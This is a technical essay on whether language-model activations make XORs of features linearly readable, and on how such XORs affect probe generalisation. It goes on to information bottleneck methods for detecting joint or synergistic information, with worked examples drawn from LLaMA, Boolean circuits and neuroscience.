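Marks found this hard to believe. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the model represents the XOR along its own direction, and that this would be useful. If a, b and their XOR have separate directions, a linear readout can compute all 16 functions of the two bits.

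Shah made this claim only about the case they had studied, and guessed that the pattern might be common. Marks set out to test the more general claim that whenever a and b are linearly readable, so is their XOR, even if the model has no reason to compute it.

### Probing for XORs with no obvious use

Marks used about 1,500 statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and a similar number of negated ones. He put "Alice:" before half the statements and "Bob:" before the rest. Each statement then had three binary features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true.

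He ran the statements through LLaMA-2-13B, recorded the activations of layer 14 at the final full stop, and trained logistic regression probes on 80% of the statements. The probes recovered XORs of these features with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on the remaining 20%. The most surprising case was the XOR of "Alice" and "not", because it has no natural meaning.

Testing on separate statements was essential because each activation vector has 5,120 values, and a weighted sum of that many values can generally fit any labelling of 2,400 training statements. Accuracy also has to exceed 75%, the score of a probe that computes the OR.

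In another test, Marks split the statements into negated and unnegated groups and subtracted each group's average activation from the activations in that group. A linear probe could then no longer read "not", but it could still read the XOR of "not" and "Alice". With both features coded as ±1, the XOR is (up to sign) their product, which averages zero within each group, so the subtraction leaves it unchanged.

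Marks got similar results when he moved the names to the end of the statements. He also succeeded with text that the model had generated at random, followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

Other researchers' quick checks were less successful. One used a different model and 100,000 product reviews, each preceded by "Alice" or "Bob". Probes recovered the name and the review's sentiment with more than 90% accuracy, but the XOR with at most 75%, which a probe could score by computing OR instead. Others found that XOR probes on Pythia-70M exceeded 75% only in the last layer after 16,000 training steps. These preliminary checks suggest that XORs are not readable in every model or for every pair of features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the more general point that evidence that one feature is represented linearly doesn't justify the same conclusion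 about another.

A layer can also hold only a limited number of XORs. If the claim applied to all features, it would also apply to XORs of XORs, and so to every parity. Marks pointed out that N features have about 2^N parities. If the features can occur in any combination, no parity is a weighted sum of the others, so a layer with 5,120 dimensions can provide exact linear readouts of at most 5,120 parities. Thirteen features have 8,191. Even counting only the features and their pairwise XORs, 101 features require 5,151 dimensions. A probe can work with fewer dimensions because its output only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold, but a language model can't provide a clean direction for every XOR of the many features it represents.

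### Controls with random weights

A large non-linear network might make some XORs linearly readable by chance. To test this, Marks shuffled the values within each of LLaMA's weight matrices along one dimension. This keeps the typical size of the weights but destroys what the model has learned. "Alice" and "not" were still linearly readable, but the probe for their XOR did no better than the 75% baseline. In this case, the readable XOR seems to depend on training.

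Some of the probes on the shuffled model scored below 50%, which is worse than random guessing. Marks traced this to how he had split the data, which let chance correlations in the training set reverse in the test set. Suppose ten statements mention India, and five of them are true. If the training set contains all five true ones and three of the false ones, a probe may learn that "India" suggests truth. The two statements left for the test set are both false, so the probe would misclassify them.

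In a different control, Fabien Roger passed vectors of ±1 values through ten randomly initialised ReLU blocks with skip connections and probed for the XOR of two input values. The probe could recover the XOR when the input consisted of many copies of a shorter vector, but not when all the input values were independent.

The number of pairs may explain why. Suppose the network has 512 dimensions. If the input holds 512 independent fair bits, there are 130,816 pairs. The XORs of different pairs are uncorrelated, so linear readouts can account for at most 512/130,816 of their variance on average, or 0.4%. If the input instead holds 16 bits repeated 32 times, there are only 120 distinct pairs, and the network has enough dimensions to represent all their XORs linearly.

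Roger's finding makes the shuffled LLaMA result harder to interpret. Trained language models often represent a feature redundantly, and shuffling the weights may destroy this redundancy. If it does, random non-linear mixing could still explain why XORs are readable in a trained model, as long as training first creates redundant features for it to mix.

### Why a trained model might contain the XOR

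*Useful computation.* A model may compute something else that makes the XOR readable. For bits coded as 0 and 1, XOR equals a + b − 2ab, so a linear probe that can read a, b and their AND can also read the XOR. For example, it is useful for a model to detect that a first name is Michael and the last name is Jordan, and if it also represents each name separately, a probe can read the XOR of the two.

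The AND of "Alice" and "not" has no such meaning. But a model may have many useful features that each correlate slightly with the AND, and a probe could add them up. Marks considered this the most likely explanation, although he found it surprising that such indirect signals would give nearly perfect accuracy.

*Compressed Computation* gives a small example of one computation making others readable. In it, Adam Newgas trained a network with 1,000 ReLU neurons to output the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, with only three inputs active at a time. For any pair a and b, the neurons fall into four classes by the signs of their weights on a and b. The table shows each class's approximate output, ignoring the other inputs.

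| a | b | P: both positive | Q: only a positive | R: only b positive | S: both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combination 4(P + S − Q − R) gives the AND. The same neurons also give the XOR, as (Q + R − 2S)/0.15, although the network was trained only on the AND.

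*Interference.* A model may compute one feature slightly differently when another is present. Attention heads that carry information about both features have to divide their attention between them, and a neuron that responds to both may behave differently once one of them has activated it. Suppose a is ±1 and the model represents it as a times a vector v₊ when b = 1 and a times v₋ when b = −1. In both cases, the result equals

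a·v + ab·d, where v = (v₊ + v₋)/2 and d = (v₊ − v₋)/2.

The second term is an XOR direction, which exists whenever v₊ and v₋ differ. A consistent imprecision in the model is enough to produce it, even if the model doesn't compute the XOR for any purpose.

Early layers have no information about which combinations of features later layers will need, so they might compute many in advance, most of which go unused. If so, unused XORs should become rarer when researchers remove unneeded weights from a model or train a smaller model to reproduce its outputs.

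Shah expected both usefulness and accident to play a part. He also doubted that we can tell which XORs are useless, since a model may use XORs with "not" to handle negation. Marks found this plausible and thought the XOR of "true" and "banana" was a better example of a useless one. Whether XORs arise from usefulness or accident, Shah expected those of three or more features to be rarer, because accidental effects should weaken as more features combine and models should have fewer uses for such XORs. Marks objected that the two-way XORs in his experiments already seemed useless, so usefulness alone doesn't explain why a model would stop at two features.

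### How a probe can read a weak XOR

Probe accuracy doesn't show how prominent a feature is. Let a and b be independent and ±1 with equal probability, and suppose the representation is

x = (a, b, c·ab).

The number c sets the strength of the XOR. The variances of the three coordinates are 1, 1 and c², so at c = 0.2 the XOR accounts for 0.04/2.04, or about 2%, of the total variance. If we add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate, the third coordinate, which is ±0.2, changes sign only when its noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction. A probe that reads only this coordinate is therefore right about 98% of the time.

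Researchers in this debate call a direction *salient* if the representation varies a lot along it. Marks's data suggest that the XOR he found was much less salient than its inputs. He calculated the principal components of the activations, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. "Not" appeared along the first component and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth component onwards.

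A later layer can still use a weak direction. If the layer multiplies the third coordinate by five, the XOR becomes as strong as a and b, although the noise grows by the same factor. Low salience is not evidence that the model ignores the XOR, and an analyst has to intervene on the direction to find out whether the model uses it.

### Why the XOR could stop other probes from generalising

Marks worried that readable XORs would make ordinary probes less reliable when the data changes. Suppose we train a probe for a on data in which b is always 1. Since ab then equals a, the XOR coordinate predicts a as well as the first coordinate does, and the probe will use both. If b changes to −1, the XOR coordinate equals −a and pushes the probe toward the wrong answer.

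In the example, the training points are (1, 1, c) and (−1, 1, −c). A maximum-margin probe, which places the boundary as far as possible from both, weights the coordinates by 1, 0 and c. Its score is

a + c·(c·ab) = a(1 + c²b).

When b = 1, the score is a(1 + c²), which always has the right sign. When b = −1, it is a(1 − c²), which has the right sign only if c is less than 1. The table shows how accurate this probe is when b = −1, with the same noise as before.

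| c | XOR's share of the signal variance | Accuracy for a when b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 29% | 92% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 38% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 53% | 0% |

Marks's original argument assumed that a, b and the XOR were equally salient (c = 1), which predicts 50% accuracy. He noted that probes often generalise much better than that. Shah replied that basic features are probably more salient than their XORs, and that a probe could then still classify everything correctly, but with less confidence. He is right in this example, where a feature twice as strong as the XOR is enough for that.

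However, many weak XORs together can make a probe's answers wrong, even when one alone cannot. Suppose 30 features are constant in the training data, and the XOR of each with a has a strength of 0.2. The probe's score is then a(1 + 0.04s), where s is the sum of the 30 features. All of them are 1 in training, so the score is 2.2a. If half of them change to −1, the score falls to a. If all of them do, it becomes −0.2a and every answer is wrong. This fits Marks's observation that probes tend to generalise worse the more the new data differ from the training data, and supports his view that greater salience reduces the problem without removing it.

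An ordinary spurious correlation can't explain this failure, because b is constant in training and so can't correlate with a. Shah described the failure as a spurious correlation between a and ab, which is also accurate, but the two descriptions suggest different remedies. A researcher can balance the training data for a few known features, but can hardly do so for every XOR of the features the model tracks.

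It isn't always clear which features are basic. If u is the XOR of a and b, then a is also the XOR of u and b. In Marks's statements, for example, truth is the XOR of whether the city is in the named country and whether the statement contains "not" (up to which value we call 1). A model might represent the match between city and country more strongly than the truth of the whole statement. A truth probe trained only on unnegated statements would then rely mostly on the match and fail on negated ones. Marks found that his truth probes generalised well from "Alice" statements to "Bob" statements but less well from unnegated to negated ones, as we would expect if the model represented the match strongly.

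### Two tests from neuroscience

Neuroscientists had already studied a similar mixture of features in the brain. A neuron has *nonlinear mixed selectivity* if it responds to a combination of features in a way that separate responses to each can't explain. For example, a neuron with the response a + b + ab has it, but would not without the ab term. Rigotti and colleagues reported such neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys in 2013, and argued that they make the population's activity higher-dimensional, so that a linear readout can compute more functions of the task's features. The researchers could still decode a feature from the population after removing each neuron's individual selectivity for it. The number of dimensions fell when the monkeys made errors, which suggests that the extra dimensions matter for behaviour.

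In a 2020 study of the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, Bernardi and colleagues combined a measure of dimensionality with a test of whether a linear decoder trained under some conditions works under others. The example x = (a, b, 0.2ab) shows why both are useful. The three ways to divide its four points into two equal groups are by a, by b and by their XOR. A linear readout succeeds at all three, with nearly 100% accuracy for a and for b and 98% for the XOR, so the representation has the maximum dimensionality by this measure.

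The transfer test distinguishes the XOR from a and b. If we train a probe to read the variable a using only cases where b = 1, it is almost always right when tested on cases where b = −1. The same is true for b with the roles swapped. But a probe trained to read the XOR when b = 1 mostly learns a, because the XOR and a are identical in those cases. When b = −1 they are opposites, so the probe is almost always wrong. A representation can therefore have a readable XOR and still keep a and b in a form that transfers across conditions.

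### Measuring more than probe accuracy

In Roger's experiments, random networks made XORs readable only under certain conditions. But wide enough random networks can make many features readable. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows this under mild conditions for continuous features of the input, such as the position of an object. The required width grows in proportion to the number of features and also depends on how complex they are as functions of the input.

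In a simulation, researchers passed two random coordinates through 256 fixed cosine functions and then through a small ReLU network. A linear probe on an untrained network recovered the coordinates almost perfectly once the network had about 100 neurons per layer, and a probe on a trained network did no better. They propose three further measurements to tell trained and untrained networks apart.

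*Reverse predictivity* turns the probe around. Instead of predicting the features from the activations, the analyst predicts the activations from the features, using a linear model, and reports the share of variance explained:

R²_rev = 1 − (unexplained variance of the activations)/(total variance of the activations).

This share is close to 1 if the features account for most of the variance in the representation, and low if they are readable but account for little of it. With r features, it cannot exceed the share of variance in the top r principal components, so Kutluozen and colleagues also report it as a fraction of this ceiling.

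In the example with c = 0.2, ignoring noise, a explains 49% of the variance, which is the ceiling for a single feature. The XOR explains only 2%, or 4% of that ceiling, even though a linear probe can read both.

*Spectral concentration* measures how well the features predict the top principal components, rescaled to equal variance. It shows whether the features lie along the main directions of the representation, regardless of how much variance each has.

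*Transfer* is the test used in neuroscience: the analyst trains a probe under one condition and tests it under another.

In the simulation with 1,024 neurons per layer, both the trained and the untrained networks had a forward R² (the usual probe score) of 1.000. But reverse R² was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for a network trained to report the coordinates, and 0.99 for one trained with an additional penalty on large weights. Reading a feature from a weak direction takes a large weight. In the example above, reading the XOR at full strength takes a weight of five, while reading *a* takes a weight of one. The penalty discourages large weights, so training moves the features into strong directions.

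The other two measurements separated the networks less clearly. At this width, spectral concentration was 0.71 for the untrained network and 1.00 for the trained one, but the gap was much larger in narrower networks. Transfer also improved with width until the untrained network came close to the trained one.

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested image models. They drew simple scenes with people and animals in two visual styles, and probed DINOv3-B/16, a pretrained vision transformer, for the figures' positions. They compared it to the same architecture with random weights.

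| Measurement | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a fraction of the ceiling (one style) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Prediction of the top 32 components, rescaled | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Correlation after training on the other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Tuning the probe's penalty on large weights raised the random network's forward R² to 0.66, so the usual probe score had understated how much the probe could read from that network. The random network still did not match the pretrained one, although it had in the simulation. LLaMA with shuffled weights gave a similar result for XOR. In theory, wide random layers can make a feature readable, but real models may not be wide enough.

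The pretrained model was also far from the ideal case, since the positions explained only about a third of the variance they could have. Kutluozen and colleagues don't consider this a defect, because a general-purpose model has to represent much more than the features a researcher happens to choose.

A low score on reverse predictivity or spectral concentration doesn't show that a feature is unimportant. Both measurements favour features with high variance and give low scores to features that are rarely active or that the model represents along a curve. A higher score isn't always a sign of learning either. On two standard sets of artificial images, the pretrained model recovered the features better than the random one but had lower reverse predictivity.

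The study did not test XORs. To apply its measurements to Marks's results, a researcher could report how much of the activations' variance the XOR of "Alice" and "not" explains, and how much each feature explains alone. The researcher could then train the XOR probe on statements about cities and test it on statements about another subject.

### When features occur in new combinations

A probe can also fail to transfer without any XOR in the representation. Language models are thought to represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so the directions of different features overlap. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features that are linearly *represented* (the activations are a weighted sum of feature directions) from features that are linearly *accessible* (a weighted sum of the activations recovers them). *How Many Features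 Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that linear accessibility requires more dimensions than linear representation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with a million features, of which 100 are active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a non-linear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them and a linear one about 20,000.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how a probe can fail. Let their directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and suppose two features are active at a time.

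| Active features | Activations | Is feature 1 active? | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1) | yes | yes |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | no | yes |
| 1 and 3 | (0, −1) | yes | no |

The maximum-margin probe for the first two rows outputs yes if 2x + y > 0.5. In the third row 2x + y is −1, so the probe gives the wrong answer. The linear rule x > −0.5 works for all three rows, but the training data aren't enough to identify it. In training, feature 1 is active exactly when feature 3 is not, so the probe partly learns to detect the absence of feature 3. This failure comes from a spurious correlation between basic features, unlike the failure Marks described.

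Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this kind of shift on synthetic data with between 50 and 10,000 features. They compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders and sparse coding. Sparse coding runs a separate search on each input to find a small set of feature directions that reproduces the activations. When it was given the true directions, it reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations, regardless of the number of features. When it had to learn the directions, it reached about 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it did worse than the probe with many more features.

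Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over linear probes, and more training data didn't help them. Using sparse coding with the autoencoder's directions didn't help much either, because many of those directions were wrong. Anyone hoping to separate basic features from XORs by looking at an autoencoder's dictionary may therefore find that the dictionary doesn't contain the basic features.

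The evidence from language models is weaker. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, linear probes 95.6% and sparse autoencoders 94.6%. These tasks held out no combinations of features, so the results don't show whether probes on language models fail in the same way.

Holding out combinations also requires care when the target is itself an XOR. If the training data for x = (a, b, 0.2ab) lack the case in which both features are present, the XOR is identical to the OR on the other three cases, so a maximum-margin probe relies mainly on a and b. It then misclassifies the missing case, even though the representation has a direction for the XOR. The training data therefore have to include all four combinations of a and b. To test whether the XOR probe transfers, the researcher has to vary something else, such as the subject of the text.

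## What information bottlenecks do when the needed information is joint

The information bottleneck (IB), which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, builds a new representation, whereas a probe is trained to predict a target from an existing one. The IB compresses the input X into a variable U that keeps as little information as possible about X and as much as possible about the target Y. When Y depends on several inputs jointly, the result depends on where the compression takes place. An encoder that receives all the inputs can combine them first and keep only Y. If each input has its own encoder, no encoder can compute Y alone, so each has to pass on part of its input.

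### One encoder for both inputs

The IB chooses the encoder that maximises

I(U;Y) − β I(U;X).

The number β is the penalty for each bit the encoder keeps about the input. The encoder keeps a lot when β is low and only what is most useful for predicting Y when β is high.

For XOR, X consists of two fair bits a and b, and Y is a XOR b. The encoder computes U from X alone, so U cannot carry more information about Y than about X, or more than the 1 bit that Y contains. An encoder that outputs a XOR b reaches both limits. It maps (0,1) and (1,0) to one value and (0,0) and (1,1) to the other, so U keeps 1 of the 2 bits of information in X, and that bit determines Y. An encoder limited to R bits, where R < 1, can output the XOR with probability R and a blank otherwise, which gives R bits about Y.

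The ordinary bottleneck therefore handles XOR without difficulty, but it doesn't show that the information was joint. The trade-off between compression and prediction would be the same if Y were a copy of a or the parity of three bits. In all three cases, the best encoder that keeps R bits gets R bits about Y, for any R up to 1.

Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, explain that the bottleneck acts too late, after the encoder has processed the complete input, so the encoder can combine the parts in arbitrarily complicated ways without penalty. An analyst could still discover the XOR by checking that U is unrelated to a and to b separately. But that is the interaction information calculation with U as the target, and the bottleneck contributes nothing to it.

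Varying β doesn't help either. For XOR, the best encoder keeps the full bit if β is below 1 and nothing if it is above 1. *Partial information decomposition* (Kolchinsky, 2024) recommends modifying the objective in such cases, for example by penalising the exponential of I(U;X). Varying β can then produce intermediate encoders, but for XOR they are only noisy copies of Y.

The IB also does not account for how easily a predictor can read Y from U. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) proposes a version that measures both compression and prediction relative to a chosen family of predictors, such as linear classifiers.

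### A separate encoder for each input

The distributed information bottleneck gives each source Xᵢ its own encoder, which produces Uᵢ, and combines the results only afterwards. It maximises

I(U₁,…,Uₙ;Y) − β Σ I(Uᵢ;Xᵢ).

The method comes from communication problems, such as compressing video from several cameras when each camera has no access to the others' recordings. Murphy and Bassett use it to analyse which parts of an input matter. The number of bits each encoder keeps indicates how much information from that source is needed for the prediction.

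For XOR, the encoder for a cannot compute the answer because it never receives b. Suppose it keeps half a bit by flipping a with probability p. The result carries 1 − h(p) bits about a, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, so p has to be about 0.11. The encoder for b does the same. The XOR of the two noisy bits is wrong when exactly one of them has flipped, which has a probability of 2 × 0.11 × 0.89 ≈ 0.196. Together they therefore carry

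1 − h(0.196) ≈ 0.29 bits

about Y. The two encoders keep 1 bit in total, which would be enough for the ordinary bottleneck to provide the whole answer.

Keeping a full bit from one input and nothing from the other is even worse, because the result carries 0 bits about Y. Even an observer who knew a exactly would learn only as much about Y as U₂ reveals about b, and the same is true with the roles swapped. The information about Y therefore never exceeds the smaller of the two amounts kept.

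Mrs. Gerber's lemma implies that no other method can improve on the 0.29 bits that random flips give here. For example, if each encoder passes on its bit half the time and sends a blank otherwise, both bits arrive a quarter of the time, which gives 0.25 bits.

The table gives the information about Y, in bits, when separate encoders divide the total evenly among the relevant inputs.

| Total bits kept | Ordinary bottleneck, either target | Separate encoders, XOR | Separate encoders, three-bit parity |
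|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The slow start is what distinguishes joint information from a copied bit, for which separate encoders do as well as a single one.

It also means that a large β removes joint information first. If the two encoders keep r₁ and r₂ bits, the information about the XOR is at most the smaller of the two amounts, and so at most their average. The objective is then at most (½ − β)(r₁ + r₂), so the best choice is to keep both bits in full when β is below ½ and nothing when β is above ½. More generally, a parity of k bits is kept only until β = 1/k, whereas a copied bit is kept until β = 1. If the inputs are a, b and c, and the target consists of the two bits c and a XOR b, the method keeps only c at any β between ½ and 1. An analyst who looked only at that range would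 miss the XOR, although it makes up half the information in the target.

### Tests on Boolean circuits

Murphy and Bassett (2024), in *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning*, tested the method on a randomly generated circuit that computes one output bit from ten input bits through AND, OR and XOR gates. Each encoder turned its bit into a random point drawn from one of two bell curves, chosen by the bit's value. The more the curves overlap, the less information the point carries about the bit. A neural network with three layers of 256 units then predicted the output from the ten encoded inputs. Murphy and Bassett raised β gradually from 0.0005 to 5 in a single training run and recorded how much information each encoder kept.

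The single most useful input was X₃, which passes through the fewest gates before the output. With more information available, the method added X₁₀ and then the other inputs. It kept nearly identical amounts of information about inputs with identical roles in the circuit, such as X₁ and X₂.

To check the result, they calculated how much information each of the 1,024 possible subsets of inputs carries about the output. For each amount of input information, the training run came close to the maximum information about the output, and it found most of the best subsets. In their 2022 version of the experiment, every subset that training selected was the most informative of its size.

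An exhaustive comparison is easy with ten bits, so avoiding one matters only for larger systems. Murphy and Bassett also applied the method to 100 continuous measurements of particle density in a simulated glass, to predict where the particles were about to rearrange. In glass that had cooled gradually, 20 bits selected from these measurements predicted this with 91.3% accuracy. The method can therefore handle many more sources than a full partial information decomposition, although these sources were physical measurements, not network activations.

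#### What the curves reveal about XOR gates

An XOR gate near the output of the ten-bit circuit depends on X₆, X₈, X₉ and X₁₀. If the gate's inputs were balanced, none of the four variables would be useful until the others were available. But X₁₀ was informative on its own. The 2022 paper by Murphy and Bassett attributes this to bias in the gate's other input, which is 1 more often than 0. An early contribution from one input therefore doesn't rule out an XOR gate.

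Murphy and Bassett also studied a single XOR gate with balanced inputs. They compared 2,500 random pairs of separate encoders with 15,000 random encoders that received both bits. Only the encoders that received both bits could provide 1 bit of information about the output while keeping only 1 bit of the input. Trained separate encoders followed the best attainable curve, including the points between keeping nothing and keeping everything. An exact optimiser would jump over those points at β = ½. The trained encoders probably reached them because their weights changed gradually as β rose.

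The distributed bottleneck was also compared with two simpler methods on six smaller circuits with three to six inputs. Logistic regression captured less than 0.2 bits about the output in four of the six circuits, because of the XOR gates. It did best in a circuit where only one of the four gates was an XOR, capturing 0.75 bits with 94% accuracy. Its weights still identified at least one of the most informative inputs in four circuits.

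Shapley values ranked the inputs in the same order as the distributed bottleneck in every circuit. But the bottleneck gives a curve for each input instead of one number, which helps in a circuit made only of XOR gates. Unlike Shapley values, the distributed bottleneck can distinguish the inputs to a three-bit parity from three copies of the output, because it needs all three parity inputs to predict the output fully but only one of the copies.

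#### What the curves hide

Like Shapley values, the amounts of information kept don't show which inputs belong together. If the target consists of the two bits a XOR b and d XOR e, the best encoders keep all four inputs below β = ½ and none above it, and they do the same if the inputs are paired differently. Murphy and Bassett suggest using the method to decide which parts of a partial information decomposition to calculate. Here it would reduce a layer of many sources to four, leaving few pairs to measure.

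A zero also doesn't show that a source is uninformative. If two neurons carry the same bit, keeping both counts as 2 bits instead of 1, so the method tends to drop one of them. This helps when a layer contains a, b and a neuron that has already computed their XOR. The method then keeps only that neuron, using 1 bit instead of 2, and so finds the simplest source of the answer.

The choice of sources matters here too. If the sources are a + b and a − b, a single encoder can transmit the whole XOR in 1 bit by merging the values 0 and 2 of a + b.

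The network that combines the encoded inputs can compute an XOR itself, as a flexible probe can, so comparing it with an additive predictor is useful here too.

### A bottleneck for redundant information

Kolchinsky uses a bottleneck to measure what sources have in common. His *redundancy bottleneck* turns his earlier definition of redundancy, based on the most informative signal that is still less informative than each source, into a trade-off. Choose one source at random, and let S be its label. An encoder receives both the label and the value of the chosen source and outputs a signal Q. The aim is to

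maximise I(Q;Y|S), subject to I(Q;S|Y) ≤ R.

The first quantity measures how well Q predicts the target Y, and the second measures how much Q indicates about which source it came from, beyond what Y already indicates. If R = 0, Q must have the same relation to Y whichever source was chosen, so it can contain only information that every source could supply. This gives the original measure of redundancy. A larger R lets Q include information that only some sources have.

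Suppose X₁ is a copy of a fair bit Y and X₂ is an unrelated coin flip. At R = 0, Q carries no information about Y, because any prediction would reveal that the source was X₁. Once R reaches 0.311 bits, Q can carry the whole bit when the source is X₁ and nothing when it is X₂, for an average of 0.5 bits. In AND, both inputs have the same relation to the output, so letting Q reveal its source doesn't help, and Q carries 0.311 bits about the output for every R.

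Allowing a small leak also makes the measure more stable. Suppose the target is a pair of bits, and each source is one of them. Under the original definition, their redundancy is 1 bit if the two bits always match, but it drops to 0 if they differ even once in a million cases. With R = 0.01, the redundancy changes smoothly instead. This would matter for two neurons that are nearly identical.

For XOR, the redundancy bottleneck extracts no information about Y at any R. The encoder receives only one source at a time, so Q cannot carry more information about Y than the individual sources carry on average, which is zero for the inputs to an XOR. The curve is therefore the same as for two sources that carry no information about the target even together. Kolchinsky leaves the connection between bottlenecks and synergy for future work. His algorithm has to list all possible outcomes, so it cannot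 be used on continuous activations.

### Do networks compress their inputs during training?

The best-known use of the IB in deep learning addresses a different question, how networks change during ordinary training. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that this training follows the IB principle in two phases. A hidden layer first gains information about both the input and the label (the fitting phase), then loses information about the input (the compression phase). They suggested that compression helps explain why deep networks generalise, or perform well on new examples.

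Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed this in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2019). They concluded that none of three claims is true in general: that training has these two phases, that compression causes good generalisation, and that compression results from the random, diffusion-like movement of the weights under stochastic gradient descent. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi recount in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) that networks with tanh activations showed compression and networks with ReLU did not, although the ReLU networks also generalised well.

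A single neuron shows how the activation function can produce this difference. The tanh function outputs values between −1 and 1. Suppose four equally likely inputs, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2, reach a tanh neuron with a weight of 1. The activations are 0.20, 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96. With 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, each activation falls in its own bin, so the estimate of the neuron's information about the input is 2 bits. If training raises the weight to 10, all four activations are above 0.96 and fall in the top bin, so the estimate drops to 0 bits even though the exact activations still differ. In a ReLU neuron, raising the weight to 10 changes the activations to 2, 5, 10 and 20, and the estimate stays at 2 bits if the 30 bins cover the new range.

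Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) objected that the true information cannot fall, because in a deterministic network it is either infinite or constant. On this view, the compression in tanh networks came from randomness introduced by the measurement.

In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023), Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues prove a mathematical relation between the information bottleneck and generalisation error, and conclude that controlling the bottleneck is one way to control the error. Their result doesn't show that ordinary training compresses, or that a network must compress to generalise.

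The dispute concerns I(X;T), the information that a hidden layer T carries about the whole input, so it also has little to do with joint information. For two fair input bits, I(X;T) is 1 bit whether the layer holds a copy of one bit or the XOR of both.

### A bottleneck based on synergy

Westphal and colleagues try to rescue the theory by replacing total information with a measure of how the inputs combine. Their generalised information bottleneck starts from a synergy score. Let X₁ to X_N be the input features, X the whole set and X₋ᵢ the set without feature i. The score for a target Y is

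Syn = I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σ [I(X₋ᵢ;Y) + I(Xᵢ;Y)].

This measure is the interaction information between one feature and all the others together, averaged over the features. For N features, it requires 2N + 1 estimates of mutual information, far fewer than a full decomposition requires.

#### Testing the score on XOR

Suppose Y is the XOR of two of N independent, fair input bits. For each of the two relevant inputs, the interaction information is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For each irrelevant input, it is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, because the other inputs determine Y without it. The average over all N inputs is 2/N.

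| Target | N = 3 | N = 10 | N = 50 | N = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two inputs | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0007 |
| Parity of three inputs | 1 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| Copy of one input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bit that two inputs both copy | −0.67 | −0.2 | −0.04 | −0.0007 |

The signs are correct, but irrelevant inputs dilute the score. The target is equally synergistic in every column, and whole-minus-sum would give 1 bit for both XOR and parity regardless of N. The score is therefore unsuitable for comparing networks with different numbers of inputs. For a single network, dilution only divides the score by a constant, but that can make it smaller than the estimation error.

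Leaving out the averaging step would avoid this. The separate values are 1 for the two relevant inputs and 0 for all the others, so they also identify which inputs are relevant. Redundancy can still hide an input, because if a had an exact duplicate among the inputs, both would have a value of 0.

#### The full objective

A network can combine its inputs synergistically and still give wrong answers. Westphal and colleagues therefore don't measure information about the network's output Z directly. They use a variable Q that gives more weight to combinations of output and label that occur together more often than they would by chance. With β again as the price of a bit, the objective is

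I(Z;Y) − β × (1/2N) Σ [I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q)].

The first part is the prediction term, and the part multiplied by β is the complexity term. The complexity term is low if neither single features nor the sets with one feature missing carry much information about Q.

If the network is perfectly accurate, Q, Z and Y are the same. The complexity term without β is then (N − 2)/(2N) for the XOR of two inputs among N, and ½ for a copy of one input. With 50 inputs, these values are 0.48 and 0.50, so the objective hardly distinguishes a network that computes an XOR from one that copies a single input.

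Westphal and colleagues prove that, for a perfectly accurate network, the ordinary IB objective is never larger than theirs. They conclude that optimising the ordinary objective also optimises theirs. But a lower bound can rise without the quantity it bounds rising. Their proof also applies to a network that copies one input, so it doesn't connect the IB with synergy in particular.

#### Does synergy improve generalisation?

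The case for the new objective rests on the claim that synergistic functions generalise better. Westphal and colleagues consider a function s of the clean input X and some independent noise ε. They compare two functions whose outputs carry the same total information about X and ε together, which they treat as a rough stand-in for equal training accuracy. By the definition of interaction information, the function with more synergy must have a lower sum

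I(s;X) + I(s;ε).

They argue that both terms harm generalisation. A high I(s;X) suggests that the network has memorised irrelevant details of the input, and a high I(s;ε) suggests that its output is sensitive to noise.

A two-bit example shows what is wrong with this argument. Let X and ε be fair bits, and let the correct answer be X. The function s = X is always right and has no synergy, while s = X XOR ε is right half the time and has 1 bit of synergy. Both outputs carry 1 bit about X and ε together, so by this argument, the second function is better. The argument fails because I(s;X) includes the information the network needs, and because total information does not measure accuracy.

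The example also shows that an output can carry little information about the noise and still be sensitive to it. X XOR ε carries no information about ε, but it changes every time ε does.

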